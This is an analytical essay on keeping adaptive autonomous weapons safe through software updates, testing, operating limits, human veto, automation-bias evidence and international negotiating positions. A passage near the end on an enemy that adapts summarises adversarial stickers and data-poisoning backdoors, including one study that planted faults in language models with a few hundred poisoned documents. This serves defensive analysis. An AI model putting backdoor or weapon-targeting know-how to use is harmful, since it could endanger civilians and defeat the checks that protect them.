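Suppose the enemy starts hanging nets over its trucks, and a loitering weapon's recogniser begins to miss the trucks. The force using the weapon needs eight steps to correct this, and it can save time at any of them.

| Step | What haste removes | How the failure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Footage from bad weather, jammed areas and failed flights | The new version works only where flying was already easy |
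| Label | A second opinion on unclear pictures | The weapon repeatedly attacks one type of civilian vehicle |
| Retrain | The older examples | It finds trucks under nets but misses uncovered ones |
| Test | Recordings that the software has never seen | Excellent scores, then poor results at the front |
| Approve | A person with the time and authority to refuse | After an accident, nobody can say who accepted a known fault |
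| Install | A record of which drone has which version | Two drones that look identical behave differently |
| Watch | Checks on what the weapon actually hit | Civilians report the fault before the force does |
| Roll back | A saved old version, and practice in restoring it | Attacks on the wrong objects continue after everyone knows the cause |

Bias in how footage is collected is easy to overlook. A drone that loses its link stops sending pictures, so jammed areas are underrepresented. Crews are also more likely to save a video of a burning truck than one of a tractor they left alone. The training data may then contain thousands of examples of what the software should attack and very few of what it should spare. An enemy can also plant misleading examples.

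One person would need 57 years of continuous viewing to watch 500,000 hours of footage once, so software usually has to do some of the labelling. A hurried team may let the software label everything and check only a sample. The new version will then learn the old version's mistakes, as in the feedback loops described earlier.

Even when engineers test an update, the results can be misleading. Suppose they have 50 videos of trucks under nets and cut them into 10,000 still pictures. If they set aside 2,000 pictures at random for testing, almost every test picture will have a nearly identical one in the training data, taken a fraction of a second earlier. The software can then score very well by memorising those 50 trucks, even if it recognises few others. Setting aside ten whole videos would prevent this, but it leaves fewer examples for training, which is hard to accept when examples are scarce.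 Avengers keeps a test set that does not overlap with its main dataset. The test set includes tanks in different colours, under camouflage, hidden in bushes and behind anti-drone nets.

Skipping the approval of an update saves little time, because most of the delay comes from waiting for test results and deciding whether the update needs a new legal review.

#### Releasing a version gradually

A force can install a new version in a few units first and watch what happens. Suppose the force makes 200 attacks a day, of which 1% hit the wrong object, and a faulty update raises this to 3%, and that it needs ten days to notice the fault and restore the old version.

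If every unit gets the update at once, it causes four extra wrong attacks a day, or 40 in all. If only a tenth of the units get it, the total is about four. Gradual release therefore prevents most of the harm, but the other units have to wait for the update.

Jamming also makes the fault harder to see. The test units make 200 attacks in the ten days, and about six go wrong where the force would expect two. A careful commander would probably investigate that. But if jamming hides the results of seven in ten attacks, the force sees only about two wrong attacks where it would expect 0.6, and a version without the fault would produce two or more by chance about one time in eight. Units that try a new version should therefore have a second drone overhead to film each impact. Many strike missions already include a reconnaissance drone, so this may not require many extra drones.

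#### Rolling back

If an update is faulty, going back to the old version may be awkward at the front. Some drones are stored in cellars with no connection, so someone has to find them and load the old software by hand. A drone already in the air without a link will finish its mission on the faulty version. The force therefore needs a list of the software versions each unit has, and an order that commanders can give without consulting the supplier, such as "do not launch version 14".

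Rolling back to the old version may also be a poor fallback, because the recogniser will again miss trucks under nets, the problem the update was meant to fix. It might be better to switch off automatic recognition and let pilots choose each target, keeping only the lock for the final seconds. But the supplier has to build in that option beforehand.

### The X-62A and the Gripen E

Software can change quickly under much closer control. After the AlphaDogfight Trials, DARPA moved learned dogfighting software from the simulator to the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA and the US Air Force announced in April 2024 that the team had made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

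In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to attacks, including nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI, but according to DARPA they did not have to during the dogfights. Heron's program had flown much closer to its opponents in the simulator, but the engineers had a strong reason to make the software keep its distance in real aircraft with people on board.

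The aircraft also returned from each flight with its recordings, so engineers could see what the last change had done before making the next one. A front-line unit loses the drone with every attack, and often the video too. However, the clean safety record is limited evidence of safety. Even if all 21 flights had used the same software, the record would rule out only failure rates above about 13%, and the software kept changing.

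Helsing, a German defence company, and the aircraft maker Saab tested Helsing's Centaur software on a Gripen E fighter in three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Centaur flew the aircraft in simulated long-range combat and signalled to the pilot when to fire. In the last flight, its opponent was a real Gripen D. A safety pilot could take over. Saab keeps the Gripen E's flight-critical software separate from its tactical software, so engineers can change tactics without touching the code that flies the aircraft. This design is useful for any weapon that needs frequent updates, though the published results come from the two companies that sell the products.

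Both projects show that people can change learned software quickly without crashing the aircraft. Like the simulated fights, they provide almost no evidence about targeting, because everyone had agreed beforehand who the opponent was. A safety pilot can feel a dangerous turn and stop it, but would find it much harder to notice that recognition software had mislabelled a vehicle several kilometres away.

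### Whether to update or freeze

The military argument for rapid change is strong. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* argues that advantage depends less and less on starting with the best system and more on continuing to modify it after it enters combat. In Russia, Bondar writes, civilian engineers and volunteers experiment in garages, and the state pays to mass-produce what works at the front. A country that tested every change for a year would be fighting with weapons a year out of date, and its soldiers and civilians would die as a result.

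Freezing the software can also endanger the other side's civilians. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 vehicles are military. Suppose the nets reduce the number of these that the recogniser finds from 19 to 8, and an update restores it to 19 but doubles the false-alarm rate to 2%.

| | Before the nets | Frozen software, after the nets | Updated software, after the nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged, out of 20 | 19 | 8 | 19 |
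| Civilian vehicles flagged, out of 980 | About 10 | About 10 | About 20 |
| Civilian share of flagged vehicles | 34% | 55% | 51% |

Which version is safer depends on how the weapon attacks. If each drone dives into the first vehicle it flags, the updated version is slightly less likely to kill civilians. If one weapon can attack everything it flags, the updated version will hit twice as many civilian vehicles. Both versions are unacceptable, and a force should not let either choose targets on a road with this much civilian traffic.

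The calculation also shows that a hurried test should measure the false-alarm rate. For the drone that attacks once, the update is an improvement only if that rate stays below about 2.4%. At 2.4%, it flags 23 civilian vehicles for every 19 military ones, the same ratio as the frozen version. Without a test, nobody knows whether the new version's rate is below that threshold. Testers could find out by running it on a few thousand fresh recordings of civilian vehicles, which might take an afternoon. Even an army at war could probably find that much time, but collecting the recordings may take longer and has to start before anyone needs them.

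Much of the rapid adaptation in Ukraine doesn't require this choice. Fibre-optic cables, better satellite receivers and stored map images counter jamming without changing what a weapon recognises as a target. A force could approve such changes quickly and keep the slower process for changes to target-recognition software, thresholds and target lists. The quickly approved changes would still need flight tests. An expert interviewed by UNN warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own may develop an error on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops.

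When a new recogniser is not ready, the force can let pilots choose the targets for a few weeks, or use the weapon only where there is no civilian traffic. Both options have drawbacks, particularly where jamming is heavy, but they are better than having to choose between an obsolete weapon and an untested one.

Sometimes a commander will still decide that an update cannot wait for its tests. The approval should then list the missing tests and expire after a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, unless someone has completed them. Otherwise the untested version becomes the standard one, and testers will compare the next update against it.

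## Setting limits and supervising the weapon in use

A weapon that has passed its tests and legal review may still go wrong in use. To keep the harm small, a commander can set operating limits before launch and supervise the weapon afterwards. A software change can undermine a limit that depends on the software, and losing the communications link ends most supervision even if the software has never changed.

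### Which controls still work

| When | Control | If the software changes | If the link is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Target type | Unreliable, because a new recogniser may put different objects under the same label | Works as before |
| Before launch | Area | Works if a separate, fixed program enforces it | Works if the weapon still knows its position |
| Before launch | Duration | Works if the clock is separate, and fuel sets a final limit | Works |
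| Before launch | Number of attacks | Works if the counter is separate | Works for each weapon, but not for a total shared by several |
| Before launch | Ammunition | Works | Works |
| Before launch | Conditions for aborting | Works only if the software still recognises them | Works if the weapon can detect them itself |
| During use | Monitoring | Works, but people may misread what they see | Fails |
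| During use | Veto | Works, but people may no longer know when to use it | Fails |
| During use | Recall | Works if the update left the command intact | Fails, unless the weapon returns by itself |
| During use | Deactivation | Works if a separate circuit disarms the weapon | Fails, unless the weapon disarms itself |

The ammunition supply is the only limit that holds whatever the software does and whether or not anyone is watching. A vehicle with four rounds can't fire a fifth. Hardware can also restrict the type of target. The Harpy's seeker picks up only radar signals, so a software update might make it attack the wrong radar but could not make it home in on trucks. Limits on area, time and number of attacks are nearly as robust if a simple, separate monitor enforces them.

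Limiting where a weapon is used can compensate for its poor ability to distinguish between targets. CAPTOR, an American naval mine from 1979, was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) considers the risk of a wrong attack extremely low because the mine ignored surface ships, no civilian vessels operated at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

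This is much harder on land. LOCAAS, a small American loitering weapon for finding missile launchers, could fly out 70 miles and search 62 square miles. It did well in tests, but according to Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of wrong attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A data link would have allowed supervision, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to attack.

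A weapon that searches a larger area, or searches for longer, encounters more things it could mistake for a target. If it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of civilian vehicles, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one of *n* civilian vehicles is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| Civilian vehicles met during the search | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|
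| 3 | 3% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% |

Suppose a commander accepts a 10% risk and sets limits on area and time within which the weapon will meet about ten civilian vehicles. If an update triples the false-alarm rate, the same limits now carry a 26% risk. To return to about 10%, the commander must tighten the limits so that the weapon meets only three civilian vehicles. Limits set for one version should therefore not carry over automatically to the next, even if the mission is unchanged.

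### Deciding in advance

Some attacks happen too fast for anyone to supervise, so people have to make the decisions earlier. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes this process on US Navy ships with the Aegis air-defence system. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the coming mission and prepares sets of automatic behaviours that the captain can later activate.

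In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a more formal version, modelled on the instructions patients leave in case they later cannot decide about their own treatment. Commanders would first work through the weapon's likely decisions in a simulation, which would slow down a very fast weapon, such as one that shoots at incoming missiles, and speed up a very slow one, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol. They would then set down what the weapon may do and take responsibility for it.

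This seems better than asking somebody to approve an attack in half a second. But the commanders' instructions rest on what they learned about one version of the software. If another version arrives after they sign, the instructions should lapse until the commanders have repeated at least the relevant simulations. For a weapon that learns in use, the instructions would lapse almost immediately unless the learning has fixed bounds.

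### How many attacks happen before people can stop them

Suppose a force has twenty armed vehicles, each of which can attack once a minute and uses one round per attack. A faulty update makes all of them misidentify targets from the same moment. The number of attacks before they stop is at most the smaller of

*N* × *r* × *t* and *N* × *m*

where *N* is the number of vehicles, *r* is attacks per vehicle per minute, *t* is the time in minutes until people stop them, and *m* is the number of rounds each vehicle carries.

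| Situation | Calculation | Most attacks possible |
|---|---|---|
| People notice the error and stop it in 90 seconds | 20 × 1 × 1.5 | 30 |
| The force loses contact for 20 minutes | 20 × 1 × 20 | 400 |
| The same, but each vehicle carries only four rounds | 20 × 4 | 80 |
| The same, but with ample ammunition and vehicles that stop after two minutes without a signal | 20 × 1 × 2 | 40 |

If each vehicle carries four rounds, they all run out after four minutes. Losing contact for a whole day would then do no more damage than losing it for four minutes, and the limit works even if nobody notices the fault or sends a command. While the link works, supervision is the tighter control, because it stops the vehicles after 30 attacks, whereas the ammunition would allow 80. A force needs both, and 80 wrong attacks would still be a catastrophe. Rearming resets the count, so a ground crew should check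 what the vehicles hit before loading four more rounds into each.

Ninety seconds may be optimistic, because someone has to see that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and get a command through. Scharre uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to show how opaque a complex system can be. Operators there took two hours and twenty minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open. An update could lengthen the delay because crews have to learn what the new version's failures look like.

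If the vehicles stop after two minutes of silence, the enemy can easily halt them by jamming. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) describes a drone that normally checks a target against several sources and loses all of them except its own camera. It may then lack sufficient grounds to attack and have to withdraw. A commander who expects heavy jamming will be tempted to let the vehicles continue, and one who does so should at least give them fewer rounds.

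### When a veto helps

Scharre describes a case from the Kosovo war in which an operator diverted a missile just before impact. In April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was using a missile's camera to steer it towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. The picture became clear 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. A later review of the tape showed a church and no identifiable radar. The officer could divert the missile because the link to it lasted until the end and the picture showed something a person could recognise.

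A general duty to keep such a veto is controversial. Work objects to it, citing the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. Each finds its own target within seconds, so supervising them would take 40 operators. He thinks a blanket rule would be unrealistic and might push commanders towards unguided weapons that harm more civilians.

This argument is good for the CBU-105, because a person has just chosen the group of vehicles and the munitions search for only a few seconds. It is much weaker for a weapon that searches a district for two hours, because the situation the commander based the decision on may have changed completely. LOCAAS is a better comparison for that case, and the Pentagon decided that the limits set before its launch were not enough.

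### The Patriot shootdowns

The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show what can go wrong even when people have a veto. On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a US Patriot battery detected it. The battery's display showed the plane as a radar-homing missile heading straight for the crew. The crew checked for an identification signal, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

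The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, lists many contributing causes:

- The Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles covered models from around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning.
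- The battery did not have the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
- The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

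If the crew had waited to fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. The US inquiry concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries had mistaken his jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but that the official summary explained neither failure. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). Scharre instead describes a false missile track, which he thinks electromagnetic interference probably caused. He suggests that the missile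 may have homed in on the jet because it happened to be nearby, but adds that Army investigators still did not know why it hit the jet.

The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending during the war, and none of these missiles did any damage. But crews operated the system in a "largely automatic" way designed for heavy missile attacks. This war involved only nine such missiles and 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 flights for each missile. By Scharre's count, two of the Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. The Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

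Prohibiting software changes would not have stopped the Patriot from shooting down the Tornado, because the Patriot was not learning, and narrowing its criteria for recognising Iraqi missiles would have required an update. It is also unfair to blame only the crews. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot accidents and others to how armed forces buy and develop software. Another of its cases is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John McCain* with an oil tanker. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software.

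### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. Experiments have shown it repeatedly. In a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

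*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent experiment that is closer to targeting. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to classify one and decide whether to fire on it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The researchers had warned participants that the robot could be wrong, but when it disagreed, they changed their answer in most cases. They were right about 70% of the time at first, but only about 50% after hearing the robot, which is no better than chance.

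These participants were not trained soldiers and nobody's life was at stake, so the percentages do not apply to a Patriot crew. Experience with AI may also change the bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow the AI system's advice, and those who knew a little were the most prone to over-trust it. The effect levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore make operators worse supervisors than no course, though the study did not test this.

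*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment most relevant to adaptive weapons. People used a program's recommendations and learned from experience when it tended to be wrong. An update that made the program more accurate could still make the person and program perform worse together, because the new version made mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one. A crew that knows its weapon is bad in fog will check it carefully in fog, but may miss the errors it makes in snow after an update. Crews should therefore train on each new version's known failures before they supervise it.

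Work thinks better automation would often help. He attributes the *Vincennes* shootdown to overloaded commanders and suggests that software that combined their data might have prevented it. He also cites an analysis of Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces, and that people made most of those mistakes. This evidence supports giving people better information more clearly than it supports removing their veto, since people in Holbrook's experiment did better on their own than with bad advice.

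Supervisors can reject a machine's high-confidence report if they have independent grounds for doubting it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He was right; the system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. The Patriot crew had about a minute, a broken identification check and almost no outside information, so they had much less basis for questioning the display.

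### An enemy that adapts

An enemy will study a weapon and try to make it fail. Experiments show that recognition software is easy to deceive in ways that would not fool a person. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier misread it in 84.8% of video frames recorded from a moving car. Scharre describes another experiment in which software identified images that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. A weapon's reported confidence is therefore poor protection against deception.

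Feldman and colleagues warn that developers may save money by adapting a publicly available model, which an enemy can also download and study. Adapting it changes only a small part of the network, so the original's weaknesses probably remain. They suggest maintaining several different models for the same task, possibly using evolutionary methods, so that an enemy who defeats one cannot count on defeating the others. Using different models would also reduce shared errors, but testers would have to examine each one separately.

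Data poisoning means corrupting the examples from which software learns. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed in *BadNets* (2017) that a street-sign classifier could perform normally but read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign bore a particular sticker. The fault persisted when they retrained the network for another task, and its trigger lowered accuracy by 25% on average. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a fault in language models, even those trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest model.

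In these experiments, the researchers controlled some of the training data. An enemy who can only influence what a weapon's camera sees has less control, and no public experiment has shown this kind of poisoning in a fielded weapon. But a weapon that learns in use learns from a battlefield that the enemy partly shapes. If people retrain it at a base, they can check where footage came from, leave out suspicious examples and compare the new version with the old one on data the enemy never saw. These checks are a strong reason to prefer updates that people install, though an enemy may still get past them.

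Deception and poisoning also weaken supervision if the supervisor relies on the same false information as the weapon. Devitt imagines an enemy feeding false data to a tank crew to make them think civilians are in front of a target. A separate source of information helps, as it might have helped the Patriot crew.

### Two systems reacting to each other

Suppose each side's drones have a rule to move forward whenever the other side's drones come closer. Each rule may be sensible alone, but together they can lead to a fight that neither commander ordered.

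Pricing software has done something similar. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers were offering a textbook about flies at absurd prices. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its own at 1.270589 times the first's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

A price starting at $100 would take about 52 rounds to reach the $23.7 million that one seller eventually asked. That is more than seven weeks at one round a day, which leaves plenty of time for someone to notice, but less than a minute at one round a second. Neither program learned or malfunctioned, so testing each one alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

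The flash crash of 2010 is the usual example of the dangers of speed. According to the official but disputed report that Scharre summarises, a trading program completed a large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours, and other programs reacted to it and to each other. Exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, and these tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015, but in war nobody can impose a halt on both sides.

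The argument that weapons could enter such a runaway exchange still rests on analogy. The nearest evidence is a RAND wargame, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. But people invented the weapons and played out their effects, so the game shows that the scenario is plausible but is little evidence of how likely it is. The X-31 simulations, in which two learning opponents kept adapting their tactics to each other, are real experiments, but they did not show escalation between armies. Feldman and colleagues expect opposing systems to evolve together, and support this partly by comparison with unarmed combat.

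A force can still install its own circuit breaker, which could stop its weapons after a set number of attacks in ten minutes until a person has looked at the results. The enemy might exploit the pause, so the limit would have to be higher for weapons that defend a base from missiles than for weapons on patrol in a tense border area.

### What swarms add

A swarm is a group of weapons that coordinate, usually without a person directing each one. According to Work, swarms of cheap munitions will confuse defences and make up for losses. Swarms are also much harder to supervise. A person who divides attention equally among twenty video feeds can give each one three seconds a minute, and the group's behaviour may not be visible in any single feed. Devitt argues that people would have to break down a swarm's decisions and set its limits beforehand, after testing it in simulation against many different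 risks, but presents no trial of this approach.

Swarms are also harder to test because each weapon reacts to the others. Twenty drones form 190 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If a force updates the software on half of a swarm, both versions may have passed their tests even though nobody has tested them together.

Sharing information can spread a mistake or catch it. Suppose twenty drones look at the same bus, and each has a 1% chance of mistaking it for a military vehicle. If the swarm attacks whenever any one of them reports a target, and their errors are independent, the chance of attacking the bus is

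1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

If at least three drones must agree, the chance falls to about 0.1%. That figure assumes the drones err independently, which twenty copies of the same software do not. If they all make the same mistake about the bus, the chance is 1% under either rule, so requiring three drones to agree does not help. An enemy who can fool one drone may also be able to fool the rest. Requiring agreement helps more if the drones observe the bus from different directions, use different sensors or run different software.

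A swarm can also lose contact with every person while its drones may still be able to communicate with one another, so they can go on coordinating attacks that nobody can stop. If the links between the drones fail too, a shared limit of ten attacks no longer works, because the drones can't share a count of the attacks they have made. The commander can instead give each drone its own limit before launch, or send fewer drones. Twenty single-use drones can make at most twenty attacks, even if every link fails.

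## Checking the weapon against state positions and draft international rules

A force that carefully limits and supervises its weapon may still want to know whether other states would accept it. There is no treaty to consult, but states and the Red Cross have published positions, and a United Nations expert group spent three years drafting rules. For an adaptive weapon, the most important disagreements are about how predictable it must be and how far it may change its own instructions.

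### China's criterion of "evolution"

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. One is "evolution", meaning the device learns by itself from its environment and expands its functions to a degree "exceeding human expectations". The other four are a sufficiently lethal payload, no human control during the entire task, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, and killing "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".

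China had listed almost the same five characteristics in a 2018 paper, but it used them to define lethal autonomous weapons in general, so a weapon that lacked any one of them did not count as a lethal autonomous weapon. The 2022 paper uses the list only for unacceptable weapons and adds a second class of acceptable weapons for states to regulate. It proposes to prohibit weapons that have all five characteristics, which hardly any weapon has.

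| | Lethal | No human control during the task | Nobody can stop it | Kills regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple anti-personnel mine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Original Harpy | Yes | Yes, after launch | Probably | No, it attacks only radars | No |
| Weapon that learns new target classes and has an off switch | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The mine falls outside the ban only because it cannot learn. The ability to learn makes China's list relevant here, but the learning weapon's supplier can keep it out of the prohibited class by fitting an off switch. The weapon would also fall outside the ban if it spared anything at all, because it would no longer kill regardless of target. Humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so the ban would add very little. A device that attacks everything also does not need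 to learn what to attack, although it might learn to avoid detection.

A weapon can fall outside both the acceptable and unacceptable classes. An acceptable weapon must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. The original Harpy fails that condition because nobody can call off its dive, but it doesn't fit the unacceptable class either.

Evolution would be hard to judge even as a separate criterion. A developer who expected the software to learn almost anything could claim that nothing it learned exceeded expectations. A reviewer would need a forecast of what the weapon might learn, written before use. China seems aware of the problem, since it encourages more specific criteria for both autonomy and evolution.

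China argues for a narrow ban on the grounds that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence and peaceful uses of the technology. Its model is the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which also prohibits a narrow class. States probably find it easier to give up a weapon that none of them wants, but such a ban is almost no help to someone assessing a real weapon.

### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

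The ICRC considers unpredictability alone enough to rule out a weapon. According to A News, it repeated this position in November 2026 and also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people and restrictions on all others. Under this approach, a weapon whose learning makes its effects unforeseeable would be ruled out even if it had an off switch.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) links predictability to the existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The ICRC also wants autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which could return to civilian use before the strike. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using an autonomous weapon against people would not pose a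 significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers.

A reviewer can apply each of these conditions separately, which makes them much more useful than China's list. The missing threshold is still a problem, as Blanchard and colleagues pointed out. A July 2026 draft that the ICRC supported required a weapon's targeting functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable", but somebody would still have to decide what is adequate.

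### States that consider existing law sufficient

Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Israel also considers existing humanitarian law sufficient for weapons with autonomous capabilities, though the three states' reasons differ somewhat.

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It claimed that autonomous weapons have major advantages and can significantly reduce the harmful effects of their use. It called human control important, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. These statements come from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine-generated transcript that is not an official record. Under Russia's approach,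 a state using a weapon such as the V2U would decide for itself whether people control it well enough.

In 2025 the United States objected that human control is not itself a requirement of humanitarian law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Britain agreed but replied that human control is essential for complying with the law, because people must be able to make informed judgements about a weapon and control its effects.

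Israel similarly regards control and judgement as possible means of complying with the law, not as rules in their own right. At the expert group's last session, it preferred "control and human judgment" to the older phrase "human judgment and control", which it thought might suggest that somebody must supervise the weapon continuously. Israel argued that people can also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its limits, plan the mission and activate it (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

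At that session, the ICRC agreed with Israel that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but said that the law does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack.

Pakistan described the remaining difference as one between care and capacity. If the law requires only care, a commander who acted diligently has complied, whatever the weapon was capable of, whereas a capacity standard requires that people were actually able to constrain the weapon. A commander using an adaptive weapon may meet only the first standard, having studied the test report and set sensible limits but having no means of constraining software that changes after launch.

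Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep this capacity throughout the weapon's operation, because an air-defence system may have only seconds to react. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Norway replied that the proposal did not mean constant control. If changed circumstances legally require a new judgement, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that time. This requirement would demand little of an air-defence system that fires within seconds, but a lot of a weapon that searches for two hours.

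### The dispute over "significantly"

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Under the draft, states should also restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

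Under another clause, states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" change its own mission parameters unless a person intervenes, expressly including changes made by "real-time machine learning". On the earlier scale of change, this clause is aimed at weapons that learn in use. It does not prevent people from installing a new version.

*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some observers objected to the word "significantly" at a consultation in January 2026. The obvious worry is that small changes could add up, as with the weekly updates discussed earlier. If a weapon is allowed to search 100 square kilometres and its software enlarges that area by 2% after every flight, no single change looks significant, but the area roughly doubles after 35 flights (1.02³⁵ ≈ 2).

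Deleting the word would make the rule too strict. A weapon that ends its search a minute early because of a headwind has modified its duration, so a person would have to approve the change.

It is also unclear whether "significantly" refers to the size of a change or to its consequences. Moving a boundary by 200 metres is a small change on a map 20 kilometres wide, but it may bring a school into the search area. A separate clause in the same draft, on reviewing modified weapons, is clearer because it covers modifications with "a significant impact" on the weapon's targeting functions or anticipated effects. The same test would suit changes to mission parameters, if reviewers measure each change from the last approved version.

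The term "mission parameters" leaves a bigger gap. Suppose the permitted target type is "army truck", and a recogniser that learns from its own labels starts labelling bakery vans as army trucks. The weapon would then attack the vans, even though the list of permitted targets had not changed. A narrow reading of the clause would not cover this, so the clause should apply to changes in the recogniser as well as the list.

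### What the expert group adopted

The clause seems to have become stricter by the last session, which began on 31 August 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes the draft as ensuring that only a human could change a weapon's target and mission parameters. Israel quoted an exception for changes "executed or authorized by a human".

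Israel wanted to replace that exception with a ban on modifications that would violate humanitarian law. It argued that lawful updates may take place within preset limits without anyone's involvement during the operation. China feared that the clause would lead to constant human control and rule out reliable authorisation by people. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye stated its understanding that the clause does not prevent autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person authorised beforehand.

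Most of this dispute looks solvable. A person who approves fixed bounds before launch has arguably authorised every adjustment within them, so one extra sentence could have preserved what Türkiye wanted and much of what Israel and China wanted. But Israel's replacement goes further than its argument requires. It would let a weapon add a new target class on its own as long as its attacks turned out to be lawful, and nobody could check this beforehand without knowing the new class existed.

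China's objection is consistent with the 2022 paper, even though China proposed evolution as a characteristic of unacceptable weapons. The paper would prohibit a learning weapon only if it also had the other four characteristics.

The wording also changed. In the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), Mexico shared Belgium's concern about the term "substantial" in the paragraph on legal reviews. According to another transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) series, the chair said the next day that he now used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. Buchan also uses "material" for changes that require a new legal review. Lawyers may find the word more familiar, but it doesn't settle how much change requires a new review.

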